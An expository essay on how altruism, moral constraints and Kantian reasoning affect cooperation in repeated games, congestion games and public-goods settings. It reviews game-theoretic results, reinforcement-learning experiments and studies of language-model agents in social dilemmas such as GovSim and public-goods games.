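Stronger altruism can make an agent unwilling to carry out the punishment. Against a partner that will defect, an altruist values defecting at 1 + *α* and cooperating at 5*α*. If *α* is above 1/4, it prefers to cooperate, so its threat to defect forever is not credible. But if *α* is below 2/3, it still prefers to defect against a partner that cooperates. As Alger and Weibull show in a game with the same payoffs doubled, grim trigger therefore fails for altruists with *α* between 1/4 and 2/3, however patient they are, although egoists can still use it.

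Moralists have a similar gap, here for *κ* between 1/3 and 1/2. Alger and Weibull conclude that moralists of any degree can sustain cooperation in a game like this, but this conflicts with their test for credible punishment. With *κ* = 0.4, a moralist facing a defector values cooperating at 1.2 and defecting at 1, so it would not punish by defecting. Neither kind of agent has a gap when the payoffs are 10, 8, 4 and 0. The gap appears when the gain from exploiting a cooperator is greater than the loss from cooperating with a defector.

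Alger and Weibull analyze only grim trigger, but another punishment can sustain cooperation between the same altruists. Suppose *α* = 0.5, and a robot that leaves a parcel behind must from then on carry its partner's parcels while the partner carries none. This threat is credible because both robots would accept the arrangement. The offender values carrying alone at 2.5, more than the 1.5 it gets from mutual defection, and the victim values receiving the service at 5, more than the 4.5 it gets from mutual cooperation. The threat sustains cooperation at any discount factor of at least 0.2, so these altruists need less patience than egoists using grim trigger, provided they choose a punishment they are willing to carry out.

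### When punishment is too mild

Altruism can still weaken cooperation when the punishment is credible. In Bernheim and Stark's example, two people each have one unit of a different good. Each decides how much to keep and gives the rest to the other. In Alger and Weibull's version, a person's payoff is the fourth root of the amount kept multiplied by the amount received, and each person must give away at least 1 per cent.

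Sharing equally is best for both. If someone breaks the agreement, they both go back to what they would do if they played only once. The table compares egoists with altruists who give the other's payoff a weight of 1/9:

| | Egoists | Altruists |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff with equal sharing** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **Share each keeps after a breakdown** | 99% | 90% |
| **Payoff after a breakdown** | 0.32 | 0.55 |
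| **Discount factor needed** | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The altruists are less tempted to break the agreement, but they also have much less to fear, because they go on giving each other a tenth of their goods. In the robots' dilemma, mutual defection pays 1 each whatever the robots' motives, so altruism does not soften the punishment. In the sharing game it does, and this outweighs the weaker temptation. (Alger and Weibull say the discount factor needed rises by 40 per cent, but their formula gives an increase of about a third.)

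Moralists with a weight of 1/9 need a discount factor of about 0.34, slightly higher than the altruists need. Complete altruists (*α* = 1) are not tempted to break the agreement, so they cooperate however little they care about the future.

### A rule against harsh punishment

A moral constraint can also make the outcome worse by forbidding the punishment that keeps agents cooperating. Suppose two delivery robots each score 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a robot that defects on a cooperator scores 6. The robots can also block each other's loading bays, which leaves both with 0. If one robot blocks, the other does worse with any response except blocking back, so mutual blocking is an equilibrium and the threat to block is credible.

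| Punishment | Gain from defecting | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual blocking** | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| **Mutual defection** | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the discount factor is 0.5, the robots can cooperate as long as blocking is allowed. A rule against blocking leaves only the milder threat, so cooperation ends and each robot gets 3 instead of 4. The rule lowers their payoffs even though neither robot would have blocked the other, because the threat of blocking was enough to keep them cooperating.

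The robots may still cooperate under the rule if they use another sanction. At a discount factor of 0.5, the punishment has to lower an offender's payoff by at least 2 per round, to 2 or less. Exclusion, or refusing to deal with the offender, is enough if it leaves both robots with 2. It is also credible, because when one robot refuses, the other gets 2 whatever it does. But if an excluded robot can earn 3 with another partner, exclusion is no stronger a punishment than mutual defection.

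Harsh punishments also do more damage when an agent triggers them by mistake. Suppose the discount factor is 0.7, so either punishment can sustain cooperation, and a robot wrongly concludes that its partner left a parcel behind. Each robot then loses 4 per round under blocking, but only 1 under mutual defection. The rule doesn't lower the robots' payoffs as long as they cooperate, and after such a mistake it reduces each robot's loss by 3 per round.

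### Altruism in traffic

Altruism has mixed effects on traffic too. In a congestion game, agents choose roads or other resources, which slow down as more agents use them. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay, so a value of 1 means that every equilibrium minimizes total delay.

Suppose two vehicles choose between two parallel roads. A trip on the first takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of vehicles using it, and a trip on the second always takes 20 minutes. If both use the first road, each trip takes 20 minutes and a selfish vehicle has no reason to switch. An altruistic vehicle switches to the second road, because its own trip still takes 20 minutes and its partner's drops to 10. The total travel time falls from 40 minutes to 30.

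Now suppose the vehicles are choosing between two loading docks. A dock takes 10 minutes for each vehicle using it, and each vehicle is near a different dock. Going to the far one adds 15 minutes. Both vehicles start by using the dock that is far from them:

| | First vehicle | Second vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both use their far dock** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Only the first switches** | 20 | 35 | 55 |
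| **Both use their near dock** | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A selfish vehicle switches to save itself 5 minutes. The other then has an even stronger reason to switch, and they reach the best outcome. A fully altruistic vehicle stays where it is, because switching alone would raise the total time by 5 minutes. With any altruism weight of at least one half, both can remain in an arrangement that takes two and a half times as long as the best one. They could solve this by agreeing to switch together.

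Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, extend earlier results by Caragiannis and colleagues on how large these effects can be. The formulas below are for delays that rise in a straight line with the number of users and for agents that all have the same weight *α*:

| Setting | Price of anarchy | Egoists | Full altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parallel roads open to all** | 4/(3 + *α*) | 1.33 | 1 |
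| **General networks** | (5 + 4*α*)/(2 + *α*) | 2.5 | 3 |

Altruism improves the worst equilibrium on parallel roads but can make it worse in general networks, because an altruist may turn down a move that would help it but hurt others, so more arrangements become stable. The best equilibrium may still improve. Chen and colleagues show that its cost in general networks is at most 2/(1 + *α*) times the lowest possible, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism (*α*) increases. Altruistic agents may therefore need a way to coordinate on the best equilibrium.

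Other kinds of altruism can do more damage. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) studies agents that care about some agents more than others, but about none more than themselves. The price of anarchy then reaches 17/3, or about 5.7. If some agents may care more about another agent than about themselves, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

A mixture of altruists and egoists may never reach a stable outcome. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2018) describes three egoists and one altruist choosing between two identical roads. The delay on a road is 4, 8, 9 or 11 when one, two, three or four agents use it. When two agents are on each road, the altruist switches roads to reduce the total delay from 32 to 31. An egoist on the road that now has three agents then switches to reduce its own delay from 9 to 8. This restores two agents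 on each road, and the cycle repeats. Such cycles cannot continue if delay rises linearly with the number of agents, because an equilibrium then always exists and agents that keep making moves they prefer will reach one.

A 2024 result gives conditions under which more altruists never make traffic worse. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, treat traffic as a continuous flow in which a single driver has almost no effect. In this setting, traffic is as efficient as possible if all drivers are altruists who count the delay they add for others. But a group of altruists among selfish drivers can make total delay worse than if everyone were selfish. Hill and Brown prove that this cannot happen under three conditions:

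1. The network is series-parallel, meaning that one can build it by joining roads end to end or side by side.
2. Altruistic and selfish drivers may use the same routes.
3. Drivers may use every route through the network.

The third condition rules out a hidden form of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey slower. Without it, restrictions on which routes drivers can take could produce the paradox even in a series-parallel network. The proof also assumes that delays never fall as traffic increases and that each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before. A company could use the result to check whether a fleet of altruistic vehicles might slow a town's traffic, but many road networks will not meet all three conditions.

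### Kantian equilibrium among unequal agents

Agents with different resources must also decide what counts as acting in the same way. The economist John Roemer defined it in terms of proportions. In his multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no agent would prefer that everyone multiply their contributions by any common factor. An agent considering giving 10 per cent less must imagine all the others giving 10 per cent less too.

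*Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies this rule in a model where two agents divide their money between a public good and private consumption. We can write each agent's payoff as the total public good multiplied by its own consumption, which ranks outcomes the same way as the paper's formula.

If each agent has 12, each contributes 4 in the ordinary equilibrium and gets 8 × 8 = 64. In the Kantian equilibrium, each contributes 6 and gets 12 × 6 = 72. This is a Kantian equilibrium because multiplying both contributions by *r* gives each agent 12*r*(12 − 6*r*), which is highest when *r* = 1. But an agent that could change its contribution alone would give only 3 and get 9 × 9 = 81. Sloev and Lianos assume that the agents can bind themselves not to do this and examine the problems that remain.

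Now suppose the poorer agent has 12 and the richer one has 18:

| Arrangement | Poorer agent gives | Richer agent gives | Poorer agent's payoff | Richer agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary equilibrium** | 2 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| **Kantian, scaling contributions** | 6 | 9 | 90 | 135 |
| **The same, after a transfer of 2** | 7 | 8 | 105 | 120 |
| **Kantian, scaling consumption, equal split** | 4.5 | 10.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

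The first barrier is that the poorer agent may refuse to take part. When the agents scale contributions, each ends up giving half of what it has. This triples the poorer agent's contribution and lowers its payoff from 100 to 90. Sloev and Lianos show that in this model the poorer agent gains from the rule only if the richer one has less than 1.25 times as much money. But if the richer agent first transfers 2 to the poorer one, both do better under the Kantian rule than in the ordinary equilibrium.

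The second barrier is disagreement about what to scale. Instead of scaling contributions, the agents could ask whether they would want everyone's private consumption to change in the same proportion. If consumption is split equally, this gives each agent a payoff of 112.5. The poorer agent prefers this version, while the richer one prefers to scale contributions. Both versions are efficient and treat the agents symmetrically, so neither efficiency nor the Kantian rule can settle the disagreement.

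The third barrier appears if the agents agree to scale consumption. The rule then requires only that their private consumption add up to 15. One agent can consume more only if the other consumes less, so they still have to bargain over how to divide that amount. Sloev and Lianos suggest that agents who expect this bargaining to fail might choose to scale contributions to avoid it, or might never agree to cooperate. Sloev and Lianos have not yet formally modelled this sequence of decisions.

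Kordonis objects that Roemer's rule depends too much on the status quo, because agents judge proportional changes to what everyone is already doing. An efficient outcome can also be very unfair, and he doubts that an agent would keep cooperating at a great disadvantage when it could do better alone.

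## What happens when only some agents are bound?

An agent that never defects has no protection against one that does. If one delivery robot is bound not to leave parcels behind and its partner is selfish, the bound robot gets a payoff of 0 and the selfish one gets 5.

Suppose a share *r* of all robots have this constraint, and each robot meets a random partner once. A bound robot earns 3 from bound partners and 0 from selfish ones, an average of 3*r*. A selfish robot earns 5 from bound partners and 1 from selfish ones, an average of 1 + 4*r*. The selfish robot earns 1 + *r* more, and this advantage grows as more robots are bound. But once bound robots make up more than a third of the population, each earns more than the 1 it would get if no robot had the constraint.

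Restraint does better when it is conditional and the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose a "copier" cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its partner did last. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and the row agent can expect these totals:

| | Partner is a copier | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copier** | 30 | 9 |
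| **Defector** | 14 | 10 |

A copier uses the first round to find out whether its partner is a defector. It scores 1 point less than a defector would if the partner is a defector, and 16 points more if the partner is another copier. It therefore does better than a defector on average if more than one partner in 17 is a copier. Agents that meet only once cannot test a partner this way, so they have to judge it before they act.

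### Cooperating only with cooperators

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on such judgments in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that benefits it most, so it defects in every prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser also pursues its own gain, but cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If there are only these two kinds, a constrained maximiser cooperates only with agents it believes are also constrained maximisers. Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser if agents are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition imperfectly but better than by guessing.

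The payoffs determine how accurately constrained maximisers must tell each other from straightforward maximisers. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and loses out. Two constrained maximisers that fail to recognise each other both defect.

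1. Both kinds of agent get at least 1 from mutual defection, except when a constrained maximiser makes a mistake.
2. A constrained maximiser gains 2 when it cooperates with its own kind, which happens with probability *rp*. It loses 1 when a defector fools it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its average is 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
3. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 when it fools a constrained one, which happens with probability *rq*. Its average is 1 + 4*rq*.
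4. Constraint pays if 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 4*rq*. Dividing by 2*rq* gives:

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* = 0.8, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 2.06 | 0.39 |
| **0.5** | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| **0.1** | 6.5 | 0.12 |
| **0.01** | 51.5 | 0.016 |

Constrained maximisers can be fooled fairly often and still benefit from restraint when they are common, but they have to be almost infallible when they are rare. Gauthier's argument therefore explains why agents would keep up an established practice of restraint better than it explains how the practice could begin.

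One objection is that defectors can learn to imitate the disposition. If nobody can tell an impostor from a constrained maximiser, *p*/*q* is at most 1, and the condition fails however many constrained maximisers there are. Gauthier replies that constrained maximisers have every reason to get better at detecting impostors. The economist Robert Frank added in 1988 that people show their character through emotions that are hard to fake. But impostors have the same reason to get better at imitation, and neither Gauthier nor Frank shows whether detection will keep up.

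Artificial agents that see only each other's conduct, as when Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's agents build ethical images of one another, can be fooled by an impostor that behaves well until it has most to gain from cheating. Agents have better evidence if they can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that a program which cooperates only with exact copies of itself can sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. This test excludes all impostors, but it also excludes any honest program whose code differs by a single line.

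A second objection is that acting on the disposition is irrational, even though having it benefits the agent. By the time the agent chooses, the partner's decision no longer depends on the agent's, and defecting earns 5 instead of 3. Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and on that view a constrained maximiser has done this to itself. Gauthier held that an action is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt.

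That seems to prove too much, because it may also be rational to adopt a disposition to retaliate ruinously, in the hope of never having to. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier therefore narrowed his claim to say that keeping a commitment is rational if the agent ends up better off than if it had never made the commitment. A robot that keeps its side of a bargain meets this condition because it gets 3 where it would have had 1, but an agent that carries out a failed threat does not. The dispute matters less for a program that cannot alter itself, since the only choice left is the designer's choice between dispositions.

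Peter Danielson, who tested Gauthier's ideas with simple programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992), found a different weakness. A constrained maximiser that meets an unconditional cooperator gets 3 by cooperating, though it could safely get 5 by defecting. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" defects in this case, and cooperates only when the other agent's cooperation depends on its own. Gauthier has no obvious objection to this if self-interest is the only reason for restraint. The same reasoning leaves outsiders unprotected, because two sellers that recognise each other as constrained maximisers can form a cartel.

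### Morality that survives selection

Gauthier's agents have to recognise each other. Alger and Weibull (2013) showed that moral agents, whose preferences they call *Homo moralis*, can persist even when nobody can identify them, as long as agents of the same type meet more often than they would by chance.

Suppose everyone in a population takes action *x* and a few newcomers take action *y*. Let *σ* be the chance that a newcomer's partner is another newcomer, even though newcomers are rare. The residents almost always meet each other and earn π(*x*, *x*). The newcomers earn:

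(1 − *σ*)π(*y*, *x*) + *σ*π(*y*, *y*)

If no *y* makes this greater than π(*x*, *x*), newcomers cannot spread. A moralist with *κ* = *σ* uses the same formula to value doing *y* when its partner does *x*. So when such moralists settle on *x*, no newcomer can improve on it. Selection acts only on the payoffs, yet it favours agents that give some weight to what would happen if their partner acted the same way.

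In the robots' dilemma, rare defectors among cooperators earn 5(1 − *σ*) + *σ*, which is less than the cooperators' 3 if *σ* is above one half. Rare cooperators among defectors earn 3*σ*, which is more than the defectors' 1 if *σ* is above one third. Between these values the two types coexist. At *σ* = 0.4, for example, the population settles with a third of its members cooperating.

Families can produce this much assortment. If one parent has a rare trait and each of two siblings copies a parent at random, a child with the trait has a sibling with it half the time. With random matching, *σ* is zero and only selfish behaviour survives, so the argument does not predict that a lone moral agent will survive among strangers. It also assumes that agents cannot see each other's preferences. When they can, a motive may survive because of how others respond to it, and the best degree of morality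 need no longer equal *σ*.

Experiments with people offer some support for such preferences. In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) let participants either do nothing or take a gain *G* that cost another person *L*. The person who got to choose was selected at random. In half of the decisions, participants were told only that they were the one choosing, and in the other half they were told that they were equally likely to be the other person.

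In the model, a participant who ignores the possible reversal of roles takes the gain if *G* is at least *β*(*G* + *L*), where *β* measures dislike of being ahead. A participant who considers the reversal subtracts *κL* from *G* before making the same comparison. With *G* = 4, *L* = 6, *β* = 0.2 and *κ* = 0.4, the first participant takes the gain because 4 is greater than 2, and the second declines it because 1.6 is less than 2.

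Participants chose the selfish option less often when the instructions mentioned the possible reversal. They chose it more often when the instructions described it as selling a defective good, although the payoffs were the same. The estimates of *κ* also differed between the market and neutral wordings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection gives each individual a fixed degree of morality.

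### Kantian agents among self-interested ones

Selection disfavors full Kantians more strongly, because self-interested partners can exploit them. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* that under Roemer's rule of scaling everyone's contributions together, the outcome depends on what counts as a contribution of zero.

Suppose two agents pay into a public good. Each gains twice the total paid in and loses half the square of its own payment. A self-interested agent pays 2 whatever its partner does, but if both pay the same amount, they do best by paying 4 each.

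| Pair | Payments | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Two self-interested agents** | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 |
| **Two Kantians** | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| **Kantian that scales whole payments, self-interested partner** | 3.24 and 2 | 5.24 and 8.47 |
| **Kantian that scales payments above 2, self-interested partner** | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 |

In the third row, the Kantian pays more than its partner because it imagines that the partner's payment of 2 would grow along with its own. The partner free-rides and earns more than a Kantian does among Kantians. In the last row, the Kantian applies this reasoning only to what each agent pays beyond the self-interested level. The partner pays nothing extra, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the Kantian can't imagine the partner following its example and has no reason to pay extra either.

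With this second reference point, a Kantian earns 8 when matched with another Kantian and 6 when matched with a self-interested agent, while a self-interested agent earns 6 with either. Kantians therefore never do worse than self-interested agents, and they can spread from small numbers even under random matching.

The result assumes that agents can observe each other's type. A Kantian that mistook a free-rider for a Kantian and paid 4 would end up with 4 instead of 6. Two Kantians could also both stay at 2, since their extra payments would then be zero as well. Sloev and Lianos assume they pick the better arrangement. Their Kantian applies one rule to all partners, but in practice behaves much like Gauthier's constrained maximiser and needs the same ability to recognise its own type.

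A Kantian could also choose the scale on which it measures actions. Its rule gives different answers on different scales, because doubling everyone's output in tonnes differs from doubling everyone's score on an index that rises steeply at first and then levels off. In *Moral Geometry* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026), a Kantian firm announces a scale it cannot later change and then competes with a self-interested firm.

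Without this device, the Kantian does very badly when firms choose quantities. In the earlier market, the price is 12 minus total output and there are no costs. The Kantian wants total output to be 6, the cartel level. Its rival's best response to an output of *x* is 6 − *x*/2, which brings the total to 6 + *x*/2. The total is 6 only if *x* is zero, so the Kantian sells nothing and its rival earns the monopoly profit of 36.

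With the right scale, the Kantian can come as close as it likes to the 16 it would earn as an ordinary competitor, but cannot exceed it. For example, it can sell 3.9 and earn about 15.8. On that scale, a 1 per cent rise in its own output is matched by a rise of only 0.04 per cent in its rival's. The Kantian thus avoids exploitation by reasoning almost as a selfish firm does, treating its rival's output as nearly fixed.

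When firms choose prices, the scale can bring a profit. In the paper's example, a firm's sales are 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's:

| Firm's rule | Its price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested** | 6.67 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| **Kantian, ordinary price scale** | 8.57 | 42.9 | 51.0 |
| **Kantian, chosen scale** | 7.14 | 44.6 | 46.0 |

The rival responds to a higher price by raising its own, so a limited increase helps both firms. The Kantian gains as any firm would if it could credibly commit to a price of 7.14, and buyers pay higher prices. Sloev and Lianos show only that this equilibrium holds against small changes in the firms' actions. They also require both firms' actions to be measured on the same scale, because a Kantian that measured its rival's conduct differently from its own would have given up the idea of a universal rule.

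### Learning agents with moral rewards

The agents in these models already know how to play. In experiments from 2022 to 2024, researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train small programs from scratch on a moral reward. They have since trained language models on similar rewards, so the older results are mainly useful for showing how a reward can go wrong.

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, placed 100 agents on an island. They had to cross bridges to find food, and one crossing in ten ended in the water. An agent could risk its life to rescue another, share its food with a beggar, and tell the truth or lie about where food grew. It learned how courageous and generous to be from a reward for selfishness, for earning praise and avoiding blame, or for a mixture of selfish and selfless goals. In some runs, agents could also copy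 others with the same kind of reward that had earned more of it. Lower numbers mean fewer deaths:

| Reward | Death rate | Death rate with copying |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.45 | not tested |
| **Selfish** | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| **Praise and blame** | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| **Selfish and selfless mixed** | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Agents that sought praise did little better than agents that did not learn at all, partly because seeking praise encouraged reckless rescues. Stenseke expected freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population but did not test this, since every agent in a given run had the same kind of reward.

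Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did mix them. They paired six kinds of learner in every combination for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. A selfish learner's reward was its own payoff. The others ignored their own payoff except where their moral reward included it:

- A utilitarian learner received the sum of both payoffs.
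- A deontological (rule-based) learner lost 5 points for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round.
- A kind learner gained 5 points whenever it cooperated.
- An equality learner received more the closer the two payoffs were.
- A mixed learner combined kindness and equality.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed learners always ended up cooperating with each other. The selfish learner exploited all four in every run. Only the equality learner avoided being exploited. It defected too, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. It also defected against a second equality learner half the time, and exploited the four cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. With longer training, it slowly became cooperative.

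The deontological learner was penalized for defecting against a cooperator, but against a defector it got zero whatever it did. Its losses therefore do not follow from its rule. It probably kept cooperating with defectors because of how the program chose between equal options. A rule that also called for defecting against defectors, as Gauthier's does, would have prevented these losses, and Tennant and colleagues suggest testing such norms.

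They also used the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The table shows how the selfish learner ended up against the four cooperative types, with what a perfect maximiser would have done against a partner that always cooperates:

| Game | Both cooperate | Selfish learner defects alone | Perfect maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0% | 100% | defects |
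| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | over 40% | 56–57% | defects |
| **Stag Hunt** | over 55% | up to 43% | cooperates |

Much of the selfish learner's behaviour in the last two games was a mistake, although it looks more cooperative there. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it earned 4 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. In the Stag Hunt, it earned 4 by defecting when it could have earned 5 by cooperating, so it gained nothing from its partner's loss. These figures reflect how well this learning method worked as much as how the games affect selfish agents.

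### When moral learners choose their partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, found that one kind of moral learner sought out defectors when choosing partners, even though moral agents ought to benefit from being able to avoid them.

Each population had 16 learners, eight of one type and one of each other type. The nine types were selfish, utilitarian, deontological, kind, equality-seeking, and an antisocial opposite of each of the four moral types, such as an aggressive learner rewarded for every defection. In every episode, each learner saw what the others had last done, picked a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma. Each population was run 20 times, for 30,000 episodes per run.

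Cooperation rose to about 70 per cent where utilitarian or kind learners were the majority. It settled at about 60 per cent with a deontological majority, although deontological learners cooperated nearly all the time. They mostly chose antisocial partners, which defected against them. They were penalised only for defecting against a cooperator, so the surest way to avoid a penalty was to choose partners that defected. Across the populations, deontological learners had the lowest game payoffs of any type, though they often scored well on their own moral reward. Aggressive learners did especially well where deontological learners were the majority.

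The penalty applied to the learner's own conduct but not to its choice of partner. A constraint against dealing with known defectors would have given the learner a reason to avoid them. So would some self-interest, because a learner that cared about its payoff would have preferred a partner offering 3 to one offering 0. The deontological learners had no such motive, so they are poor models of an agent that pursues a task within moral limits.

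Moral learners had little lasting influence on selfish ones. In most populations the selfish learner mainly defected, and its cooperation rate fell to 10 per cent even among utilitarians. The exception was the population with an equality-seeking majority, where it cooperated nearly 40 per cent of the time. Its partners there cooperated about as often, so their unselfish conduct alone does not seem to explain the difference.

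Selfish learners can also start cooperating without moral learners present. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi in which a population of purely selfish learners began to cooperate once they could choose partners, because a record of cooperation attracted more partners. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes selfish, short-sighted learners that can escape universal defection because some learn faster than others. Randomness in learning can have a similar effect. A rise in cooperation after moral learners join a population is therefore weak evidence for their influence, unless the experimenter has also tried adding selfish learners that vary as much as the moral ones.

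## Do language-model agents act on moral principles in social dilemmas?

The agents that Tennant and colleagues trained from scratch learned only from their rewards. A language model first learns from text that includes moral arguments, accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and advice on how to play it, and developers then train it further to be helpful. Agents built on such a model may cooperate in a social dilemma for several possible reasons, even if nobody gave them a moral reward.

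An agent may hold a principle, such as keeping agreements, that stays in force when the payoffs change. It may instead have a learned habit of agreeableness, which leads it to pay an equal share in anything that looks like a group effort. Or it may calculate that cooperation will pay, for example because its partner would retaliate. These explanations predict different responses when an experimenter changes the game:

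| Change to the game | Principle | Habit | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defection pays more** | still cooperates | still cooperates | defects once it pays |
| **Cooperation can no longer help anyone** | stops | continues | stops |
| **All payoffs multiplied by the same number** | no change | may change | no change |

Making defection more profitable distinguishes agents that cooperate out of calculation from those that act on principle or habit. Only a case in which cooperation is pointless distinguishes principle from habit, because an agent acting from habit would continue to cooperate, while one acting on principle would normally stop. An agent with a rule to contribute its share whatever the result would also continue, though it is hard to see what moral purpose the rule would serve. Few experiments include a case in which cooperation is pointless.

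### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) described GovSim, an influential early test. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the agents could fish at this rate forever. Most models emptied the lake within the twelve months of the simulation, and even the best one preserved the shared resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

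The researchers then told the agents what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount. This prompt, called universalisation, uses the same reasoning as the Kantian rule, and it made the resource last about four months longer on average. But it also included the largest catch the lake could sustain. Piatti and colleagues had traced many of the failures to agents that could not work out the long-term effects of their catches, so the prompt may have helped by supplying that number. Giving other agents the same number without mentioning what everyone else might do would have tested this.

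### Adding a moral reason to cooperate

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, compared neutral versions of two repeated games with versions that gave cooperation a moral meaning. In one story, two rival firms decide each month whether to train their language models on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 new users are available, the payoffs are:

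| | Rival respects privacy | Rival violates privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm respects privacy** | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| **Firm violates privacy** | 75, 25 | 30, 30 |

The payoff in the last cell is low because watchdogs notice when both firms break the rules, and fewer people sign up. Violating privacy still pays a firm more whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the other stories, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, or manufacturers choose between a safe household cleaner and a cheaper, harmful one.

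The researchers gave the agents no explicit goal. Each agent faced a partner that always cooperated or one that always defected, and in some versions a low payoff ended the game early. The table shows how much each model cooperated, averaged over both games:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 34.0% | 55.8% |
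| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| **o3-mini** | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions. Strategic calculation does not easily explain the difference, because an agent hoping to win over its partner had the same reason to cooperate in the neutral version. But none of the models treated the moral reason as a constraint, since even GPT-4o-mini acted against it about a quarter of the time. The results are consistent with a moral preference that the agent weighs against its payoff, but also with a habit of doing what the prompt's writer seems to want, because the stories make the respectable choice obvious.

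In rounds where a bad choice could end the game early, GPT-4o kept its payoff above the threshold every time in the neutral version but only 54 per cent of the time in the moral ones. Qwen3-235B's payoff never fell below the threshold in any version. The experiment did not raise the reward for defecting step by step, so it does not show how large a reward would make the more cooperative models defect.

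The averages also combine different moral reasons. Respecting privacy and making a safe cleaner protect outsiders, while truthful reporting protects a partner to whom the agent has made a promise. An agent could act on one of these reasons but not the other.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are better at calculating payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues asked whether this makes them less cooperative in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally. If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it, although the group gains a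 net 0.6.

Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. Members of one group received 20 extra tokens that they could keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
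| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning entries at the bottom contributed less than the four conventional models, but only the two o1 models free-rode most of the time. At low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly contributed a middling amount. Its average contribution also rose with the amount of reasoning, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. That comparison is weak because the results for o3-mini at its high setting and for o1-preview come from single runs.

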